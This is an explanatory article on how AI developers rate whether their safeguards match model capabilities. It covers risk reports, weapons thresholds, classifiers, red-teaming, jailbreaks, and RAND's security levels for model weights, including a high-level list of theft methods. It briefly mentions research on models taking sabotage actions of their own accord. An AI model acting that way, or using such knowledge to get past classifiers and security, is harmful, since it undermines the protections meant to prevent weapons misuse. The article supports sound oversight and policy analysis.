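# How AI developers judge whether safeguards match a model's capabilities

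## What a safeguard adequacy rating is

A safeguard adequacy rating is a judgment about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model's safeguards are sufficient for its capabilities. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. One example is the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. After adding these safeguards, the company has to judge whether they are good enough, and sometimes an outside reviewer does too.

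Two kinds of protection matter most. Deployment safeguards stop people who have access to a model from misusing it. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting and monitoring users, and closing accounts. Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A thief could run the model on private machines, where the developer's filters and account bans do not apply, so good deployment safeguards cannot make up for poor weight security.

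### One rating, taken apart

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first *Risk Report*, a company-wide review of catastrophic risk. The report contains four ratings, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers "non-novel" weapons, the kinds that people have made before, and the other covers new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

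| Part of the rating | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing |
| Capability claimed | Claude Opus 4.6 has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge; the older Claude Sonnet 4 has noticeably less | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons, or help novices enough to develop them |
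| Safeguards relied on | For Opus 4.6, classifiers, red-teaming, fixing of jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users and controls against weight theft; for Sonnet 4, a lighter set | Continued monitoring of capabilities |
| Verdict | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The choice of attacker governs the rest of each column. Measures that defeat an amateur working alone may do little against a state's intelligence service, and "very low" in the middle column holds only for people with limited resources. (The same is true of weight security, which the research institute RAND grades by the strongest attacker that it would probably stop.)

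The capability claim is harder to pin down than the table suggests. Anthropic calls its threshold for non-novel weapons CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside digest of the company's documentation for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. A model can know a lot of biology without reaching that threshold. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its safety policy, admitted that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk from a given model is low, but the tests are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were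 ambiguous, and stronger models are out by the time such studies finish. In cases like this Anthropic applies the stronger safeguards as a precaution, so the capability half of a rating may mean only that the company could not rule out the capability.

The middle column depends mostly on safeguards, and classifiers come first among them. A classifier is a separate model that reads what goes into or comes out of the main one and blocks or flags dangerous material. Someone has to decide what content it should allow. When Anthropic revised the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, it took comments from experts inside and outside the company, changed the written description of allowed and forbidden content, prepared new training data to match and retrained the classifier. The new version still generally triggers on harmful biology and on research that could be used for good or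 harm, but it lets through many more harmless questions. A rating that relies on a classifier therefore depends on what the classifier blocked or flagged at a particular date.

Developers test classifiers by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to find its weaknesses. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and hundreds of people have taken part. The most worrying find would be a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for most dangerous questions in a field, and Anthropic searches for any that are widely available. Some users are exempt from the classifiers, and for them the protection is the manual vetting they went through beforehand. A safeguard can also be off unintentionally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports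 a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so it was open when Anthropic issued the February rating.

Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the lighter of the two safeguard packages it calls AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 includes training the model to avoid harm and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 has the much heavier ASL-3 package. The report's summary gives both models a single verdict, though a low risk from Sonnet 4 must be due more to its weaker knowledge, and a low risk from Opus 4.6 more to its classifiers. The body of the report covers the two packages separately.

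The verdict is a statement of residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are taken into account. To call the safeguards adequate, someone must also decide that this much remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic did so at the end of its summary, where it wrote that its continued development and deployment of AI pass a societal cost-benefit test because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. A reader could accept the risk estimate and reject that argument. The company has described the same residual risk to investors more bluntly. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* (2026) quotes a warning in the company's share-offering documents that its protections against weapons misuse could "fail to operate as intended".

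In the right-hand column, by contrast, Anthropic rated the risk low because it thought the model unable to do the harm, and it mentioned classifiers only as something it might use later. Such a rating is only as reliable as the capability judgement behind it. Anthropic had to make that judgement again a few months later for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model up to then, and again concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

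### System cards and company-wide reviews

The judgement on Mythos 5 appeared in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and behaviour. System cards are older and far more common than Risk Reports, and the two overlap. The system card for Mythos Preview, for instance, listed the safeguards against non-novel weapons and gave the same verdict as the February report, "very low but not negligible". But Anthropic says its Risk Reports go further than its system cards, since they cover the company's activities as a whole, discuss security controls and deployment safeguards alongside the models' capabilities, and come out every three to six months whether or not there is a new model.

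Risk Reports and system cards differ most plainly in how many models they cover. A model that never goes on sale may never get a system card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the second Risk Report, published in August, disclosed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then Anthropic's best, and that the company had no plans to release. Staff could be using such a model, and a thief could steal it, without the public knowing it existed. Anthropic has some discretion over what it discloses, because its policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), requires the reports to include an internal model when the company itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

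A company-wide review also suits safeguards better than a system card for one model. One team may run the same classifiers for several models, and one set of security controls may protect all the weights, so a weakness in either affects every model that shares it.

A periodic review can already be out of date when it is published. The August report came out on 14 August but covered the period only up to 15 July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between those dates, so anyone who wanted an assessment of that model had to use its system card. The two kinds of document complement each other, and Anthropic has proposed in a policy paper that developers publish a system card with each release or major new capability and a risk report at least every six months.

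### From if-then policies to Risk Reports

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passed a certain level of capability, and to pausing development and deployment if it could not do so in time. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left the higher levels for later. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By March 2026, by Williams and Freund's count, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks.

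The if-then scheme had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. That month the company published a Safeguards Report explaining how the new protections worked, which it now regards as a forerunner of the Risk Reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released another forerunner, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025, together with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The report assessed the risk that the company's models might take harmful actions of their own accord, and found it very low but not fully negligible.

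Version 3.0 of the policy (24 February 2026) changed the purpose of a rating. Under the old scheme, a rating recorded whether the required safeguards were in place, and a negative rating implied a pause. Anthropic has replaced the pause commitment with a published estimate of the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. It still promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models past its chemical and biological thresholds, but it moved its more demanding standards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

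Williams and Freund, who write for the governance research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They thought the pause commitment had made releasing a badly protected model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They also reported Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since a declaration would trigger expensive measures or a halt. This matters for the ratings because a company facing those consequences has a reason to find the evidence of a dangerous capability unclear, and Anthropic concedes that in biology the evidence often is unclear.

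The second Risk Report followed in August. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a further analysis "in the coming weeks" of how fast AI is progressing inside the company and where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Other developers publish frameworks and system cards, and some have built classifiers against biological misuse much like Anthropic's. But as of March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that explained in a structured way, across its public and internal models, why it had decided to proceed. The closest equivalents they found were legal duties to file quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, and safety and security reports under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those reports go to public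 authorities, so ordinary readers cannot compare them with Anthropic's. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will adopt the Risk Report, but worry that some will copy only the weaker commitments.

### Three tests for a rating

Readers can judge any of these ratings, whoever issues it, by asking whether there is evidence for it, whether an outsider can check that evidence, and whether another company would use the same words to mean the same thing.

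Evidence has to support each part of the rating, and a verdict can be right even when its support is poor. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic rated the risk of AI speeding up science and technology dangerously fast as "very low". METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion and had significant objections to the rigour of the analysis. In its review of the August version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but, unlike Anthropic, finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

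Outsiders can check only the evidence that the company shares. METR had unusually deep access for its work on automated research, including private data from Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In such a case the public gets assurance, the confidence that an independent checker's work gives to other people, and its value depends on how much they trust the checker. Without an independent check, they have only the company's word. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the August report, on the presumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

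Comparison is the hardest of the three. "Very low" has no number attached, and Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The first can fall without any improvement in Anthropic's safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons between February and August, as the contents of its August 2026 *Risk Report* show, so its two sets of ratings are not exactly comparable. The wording also varies within the February report, in which Anthropic rates the risk from novel weapons "low" and the other three risks "very low", but describes all four as "low" in the summary.

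## Setting the protection that each capability threshold requires

Before a developer can rate its safeguards, it must decide in its safety framework what protection each capability threshold requires. Some requirements list measures. Others state an outcome, such as keeping the model's weights away from criminal gangs, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. The newest require the developer to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Most frameworks combine all three types.

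### Lists, outcomes and arguments

A list of specific controls is the easiest standard to check. In October 2024 Anthropic published the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Staff would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get temporary access to model weights, the company would plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep its offices for listening devices. The plans were not binding, but an auditor could have checked each one, and anyone could have compared, item by item, two companies that had adopted the same list.

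Fixed rules also make small lapses visible. On the same page, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of capability tests three days later than the three-month interval in its 2023 policy allowed. If the policy had asked only for "regular" testing, the delay would not have broken it. But Anthropic also decided that the three-month interval led to rushed work, and extended it to six months. The drawback of fixed rules is worse for safeguards, because attackers adapt. A company can install every control on a list and still have its model weights stolen by a method the list's writers didn't anticipate.

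An outcome requirement avoids this by stating the result and, if well written, the attacker against whom the result must hold. The developer can then change its methods whenever better ones appear. But outcomes in security are hard to observe. A year without a known theft may mean that the defences worked, that nobody tried or that nobody noticed.

The protection a threshold requires also depends on which attackers the developer excludes. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that the weapons scenario behind ASL-3, in which large numbers of people use an unguarded model, is more likely to come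 about through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That reasoning is fair for amateurs misusing a chatbot, but the edit made the standard easier to meet without any change to the controls.

An argument requirement goes further by leaving even the form of the outcome partly open. The developer has to show, with evidence, that its mix of measures contains the risk. This suits a field in which nobody knows what protection a model will need in two years, and it makes the developer explain how the capability, the attacker and the safeguards relate instead of reporting on each separately. But it sets no fixed standard for passing. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks the best remedy would be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and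 which arguments are adequate.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, similarly proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes the same rigour hard to reach.

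### Anthropic's table of plans and recommendations

Anthropic has used all three yardsticks. Its 2023 policy listed specific controls for each AI Safety Level. The October 2024 version stated what the safeguards had to achieve and dropped much of the detail. For example, a model on general release had to withstand intensive red-teaming, while the company would rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. The promise to pause remained in the policy until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026.

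Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps the design of that rewrite. Anthropic uses the ASL names only for protections it already has. For future capabilities, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make, because it thinks a list of controls would be "overly rigid". A table sets this out with a row for each capability threshold. One column gives Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, and the next gives its "ambitious" recommendations for the whole industry, which do not bind it.

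For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to the industry recommendation. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed under that standard. The industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights will make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic thinks this will probably require restrictions or monitoring that jailbreaks cannot reliably bypass, and precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside software and updates. It expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

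For novel weapons, Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much harder to meet than its own plan. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It recommends that the industry make even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. Anthropic says this would probably mean security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, a level meant to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendation for non-novel weapons, but it does not say this in the row for novel weapons.

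So Anthropic could do everything it plans and still miss the standard it considers necessary. ASL-3 security, as Anthropic defined it in 2025, does not aim to stop an employee recruited by a foreign state, and a state hacking group might well use one. An accurate rating for a model past this threshold would need to cover both columns, judging the safeguards against Anthropic's plans and against the standard it considers necessary. The policy partly provides for this by requiring each Risk Report to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold in the table and, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting the matching standard.

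The SL4 recommendation is conditional, because Anthropic says the right level depends on how capable the strongest plausible attackers are, excluding those bound by a credible safety regime. If the major powers accepted and enforced such a regime, developers could need less security against one another, and defences that had been inadequate for a model might become adequate. Anthropic reasons that a thief who must follow the same safety rules is less dangerous than one who need not, which is plausible as long as someone enforces the rules.

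The recommendations can become commitments in two situations, both involving only models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors, it will require a strong argument like the one described in the industry column and delay development until it has one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, it will match or exceed their protection, even if that delays development. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

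The argument for this design is that a company should promise only what it can deliver alone. Security against the best-resourced states may currently be beyond any single developer, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep is a poor standard for judging it. The drawback is that readers have to check which column a rating refers to, because meeting the plan means little if the plan is only to maintain the protections the company already had.

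Some of the plans are more demanding. As a safeguard against automated research, Anthropic planned to build internal red-teaming that finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and had moderate confidence that it would succeed. It then built an automated system, compared it with the bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and marked the goal complete on 6 October. Because the goal had a deadline and a measure, outsiders could at least see what Anthropic was claiming.

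### Changes to the thresholds themselves

A company can also change what a rating means by rewriting the threshold. Anthropic has done this repeatedly for novel weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially improve weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. By the February 2026 Risk Report, the threshold concerned moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, the threshold has covered models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

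Anthropic describes the attacker as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it would let such a team carry the work through from design to use without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people. The team must have needed that specialist when using only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because each new model could look like a small step if it were compared with the previous year's models.

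Anthropic explains the change only briefly, saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". This reasoning has some merit. If a shortage of experts holds such projects back, a threshold based on whether the model removes that shortage reflects the danger better than one based on whether the model helps, because almost any capable model helps a scientist somewhat.

But substituting for an expert is a higher bar than helping one. A model that saved a specialist months of work, or let a team manage with a less distinguished one, might give significant help and still fall short of the new threshold. The new wording is also difficult to test because it covers the whole chain of work, which nobody can safely run. The developer will have to infer from partial tests and expert opinion whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the incentive Williams and Freund described,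 to find that it falls just short, could easily affect the judgment.

The rewording is more cautious in one respect. The February report concerned weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, whereas the current policy covers weapons whose consequences could be comparable to that pandemic or worse. Under the new wording, a model must be able to do more to reach the threshold, but a smaller catastrophe counts. Neither wording gives a number, and the rewording is one reason the February and August ratings are not exactly comparable.

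The threshold for automated research, which also requires SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, has changed too. Version 3.0 of the policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress. The difference is large. In the policy's example, if normal progress multiplies the effective scale of a model's training by 9 in a year, doubling the rate multiplies it by 81.

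In July Anthropic added that a constant or slowing overall pace would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall trend gives reason to expect the same trend to continue. A developer whose researchers depended heavily on AI could therefore remain below the threshold, and outside the recommendations attached to it, as long as other obstacles kept the overall pace from accelerating. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

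### OpenAI's test of sufficient safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The thresholds apply separately to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI's ability to improve itself.

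OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the resulting risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

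To apply the word "sufficiently", OpenAI's staff first identify the plausible ways the harm could occur in the proposed deployment. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works and the level of effectiveness it must reach. They collect the results in a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the residual risk and any notable limitations in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, then weighs the report against the model's capability and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision.

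For misuse, the argument can be that users cannot draw the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. OpenAI gives examples of evidence for each, such as how much effort red-teamers needed to succeed or how long staff took to fix a known jailbreak, but warns that these examples are not a checklist.

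For weight security, by contrast, OpenAI lists practices that it will require for High models, including strict limits on access, layered defences, round-the-clock incident response staff and independent audits. It refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001 and describes attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". An auditor could check whether the practices exist, but because OpenAI attaches no RAND level to them, it is unclear whether they would stop a state intelligence service.

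*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. I think this conclusion is right. OpenAI does set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it can choose that level itself for each deployment, and the framework has no common figure to compare its choices with.

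OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic addresses the same concern about careless rivals by keeping its recommendations unchanged but not binding itself to follow them.

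In 2025, OpenAI had no safeguard standard for the Critical level. It promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified one, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set out the safeguards that a Critical model requires in the same announcement.

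By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a replacement, and the April 2025 text remains the one to read for biology. However, the company's practice has since changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety cases as a new process, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside users. At each stage the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it has. Considering access is sensible, since a model needs different protections in a sealed test environment than on a customer's computer.

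### Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and it ties weight security to them more directly than OpenAI does. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends a level on RAND's security scale for each misuse threshold. For help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends roughly SL2, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic thieves. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, but it recommends SL2 because the people the model would help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it from a better-defended company.

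This reasoning works if the thief and the eventual user are the same person. But a capable group could steal the weights and publish or sell them, and amateurs could then get the model without breaking in themselves. Anthropic's 2025 argument about insiders had the same gap, although it rested partly on the judgement that jailbreaks were the easier route. Google DeepMind recommends higher levels of protection for models that could automate AI research, where the likely thief is a rival state.

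For deployment, Google DeepMind's staff develop safeguards, test them against the threat and prepare a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are sufficient. The company makes the model generally available only after a governance body has found the case adequate. It presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, because strong protection at one developer does much less good if others leave equally dangerous models unprotected. A recommendation of SL2 does not mean that the company has reached SL2.

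### One threshold at three companies

The three frameworks are most alike in their thresholds for help with known biological weapons, so those thresholds allow the fairest comparison.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant help in making or obtaining, and then using, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale in the company's reference scenarios |
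| Attacker | Individuals and groups with basic technical backgrounds | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with low to medium resources |
| Deployment safeguards | Own plan: at least ASL-3, with classifiers, vetting of exempt users, red-teaming and bug bounties. For the industry: measures that are hard to jailbreak reliably | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, through robustness, monitoring or trusted access | Safeguards with a safety case that a governance body approves before general release |
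| Weight security | Own plan: ASL-3 controls. For the industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | A list of required practices, with no RAND level | About SL2, as a recommendation |

The triggers sound alike but differ. OpenAI compares models with what was available in 2021, so its threshold gets easier to cross as ordinary AI tools improve. A chatbot that only matches its competitors may still be far better than anything from that year. Anthropic states such a baseline only for novel weapons, not for known ones. The weight-security row is even harder to compare. Anthropic's phrase "opportunistic theft" roughly describes the attackers SL2 addresses, but OpenAI's list could correspond to a higher or lower level, depending on how well its staff carry it out.

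### The European Union's acceptance criteria

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories set criteria in advance for accepting systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from such models. These criteria are normally measurable tiers defined by capability, including at least one that the company's model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than it hoped, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

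The Code thus obliges a company to have a line and to respect it, and leaves the company to decide where the line goes. For weight security it works in a similar way. A signatory has to state a security goal that specifies the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state as well as insiders, with the model's current and expected capabilities in view, and then adopt measures that meet the goal. This is more than OpenAI's general phrase about adversaries, because a named attacker gives an assessor something to test. But the Code does not assign an SL to each capability, and two signatories could pick different attackers for similar models. (It also has provisions for outside assessment.)

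OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how the acceptance criteria are used. It serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU Code and as its framework under California's law on frontier AI. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its approach to the most serious risks. In the new framework, OpenAI sorts weapons and cyber risks into three tiers. For biology, the second tier repeats the High threshold almost word for word, and the third repeats the Critical threshold.

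The two documents attach different levels of harm to those words. The governance framework covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. The same capability can therefore be held to two different standards for what safeguards must prevent. OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it records a justification each time it accepts a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A regulator could use that record to see in advance what evidence should reopen the decision.

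OpenAI may also lack the unreached cybersecurity tier that the Code asks for. The top cyber tier in the May document matches the Critical threshold, which OpenAI said in September that Astra had met, and the company may not have added a higher one since. OpenAI can easily write a fourth tier, but saying what safeguards would make a model in that tier acceptable is much harder. Anthropic met the same problem when it gave up on defining its higher AI Safety Levels in advance.

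OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of common capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested marking the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI describes as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity would help compare models' general ability, but it would not by itself show whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, so companies would still need separate thresholds for biology and an agreed level of protection for each.

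## RAND's security levels for model weights

The SL2 in Google DeepMind's framework and the SL4 in Anthropic's recommendations both come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) wrote to give developers and governments a shared language for security. By then several companies had promised to protect their models in proportion to the models' capabilities. Officials could not tell from these promises which thieves the measures would stop, and two security teams could mean quite different things by the same promise.

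RAND limited the report to theft of the weights, partly because training a model costs far more than running one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than the ideas behind them. They take up terabytes, so a large copy is noticeable, and few people need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can remember a model's design. The report leaves out misuse by customers, tampering with a model, and theft of code or training data. A company could therefore reach a high security level without having any deployment safeguards.

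### Five classes of attacker

The scale starts from the thief. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools in place, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools, no access |
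| OC3, criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or, for an insider, few resources but real access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states and similar groups | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades |

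RAND defines each operational capacity (OC) class by an operation's resources, and the actors it names are only examples. The same state can fall into two classes. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company's claim to be safe from a foreign intelligence service is therefore incomplete unless the company also specifies how much the service wants the weights.

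The OC3 class of attackers includes both criminal gangs and a company's own staff. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. A developer that can stop gangs but not its own engineers only partly meets SL3, and the scale has no separate level for that. This makes it hard to place Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders.

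### Estimating who can do what

To find out what each class could do, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They compiled 38 ways of getting at model weights in nine categories, which range from software flaws and stolen logins to suppliers, physical entry and the recruitment of staff. They listed a method if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world. They also included a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence, and some newer ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

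The experts then scored each method for each class from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance that a single operation succeeds, so 1 means up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. Deceiving employees scores 3 even for amateurs. Bribery scores 1 for a lone professional and 4 for OC3. Getting an agent hired scores 1 up to OC3, then 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

The number of methods on which attackers score above 1 rises from ten of 38 for amateurs to 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase comes at OC3, partly because that is the first class to include insiders and partly because each score describes the member of the class who is best at that method. Nine methods score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for a state (the report's text gives the number as eight), so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered them.

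The scores help developers choose what to defend against, but they do not give the chance that a particular developer's weights will be stolen. The scores are based on an average technology company with ordinary defences, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

RAND used the scores to build the levels, placing a defence against a given method in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on it. For example, eavesdropping on the signals that computers give off scores 1 up to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, so protection against its simplest forms appears at SL4 and more advanced protection at SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts over several rounds to allow for measures that depend on one another and for the need for a second defence if one fails.

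### A definition and a benchmark for each level

RAND defines each level by the attacks a system should be able to stop. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, an SL2 system most professional opportunists, an SL3 system criminal syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading state groups. The SL5 definition is more tentative, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

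Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND judged to be the minimum for achieving the outcome. The lists are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

| | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Probably stops criminal syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Probably stops most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) |
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
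| Use | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder | Confidential computing where available, and special hardware at every external interface |
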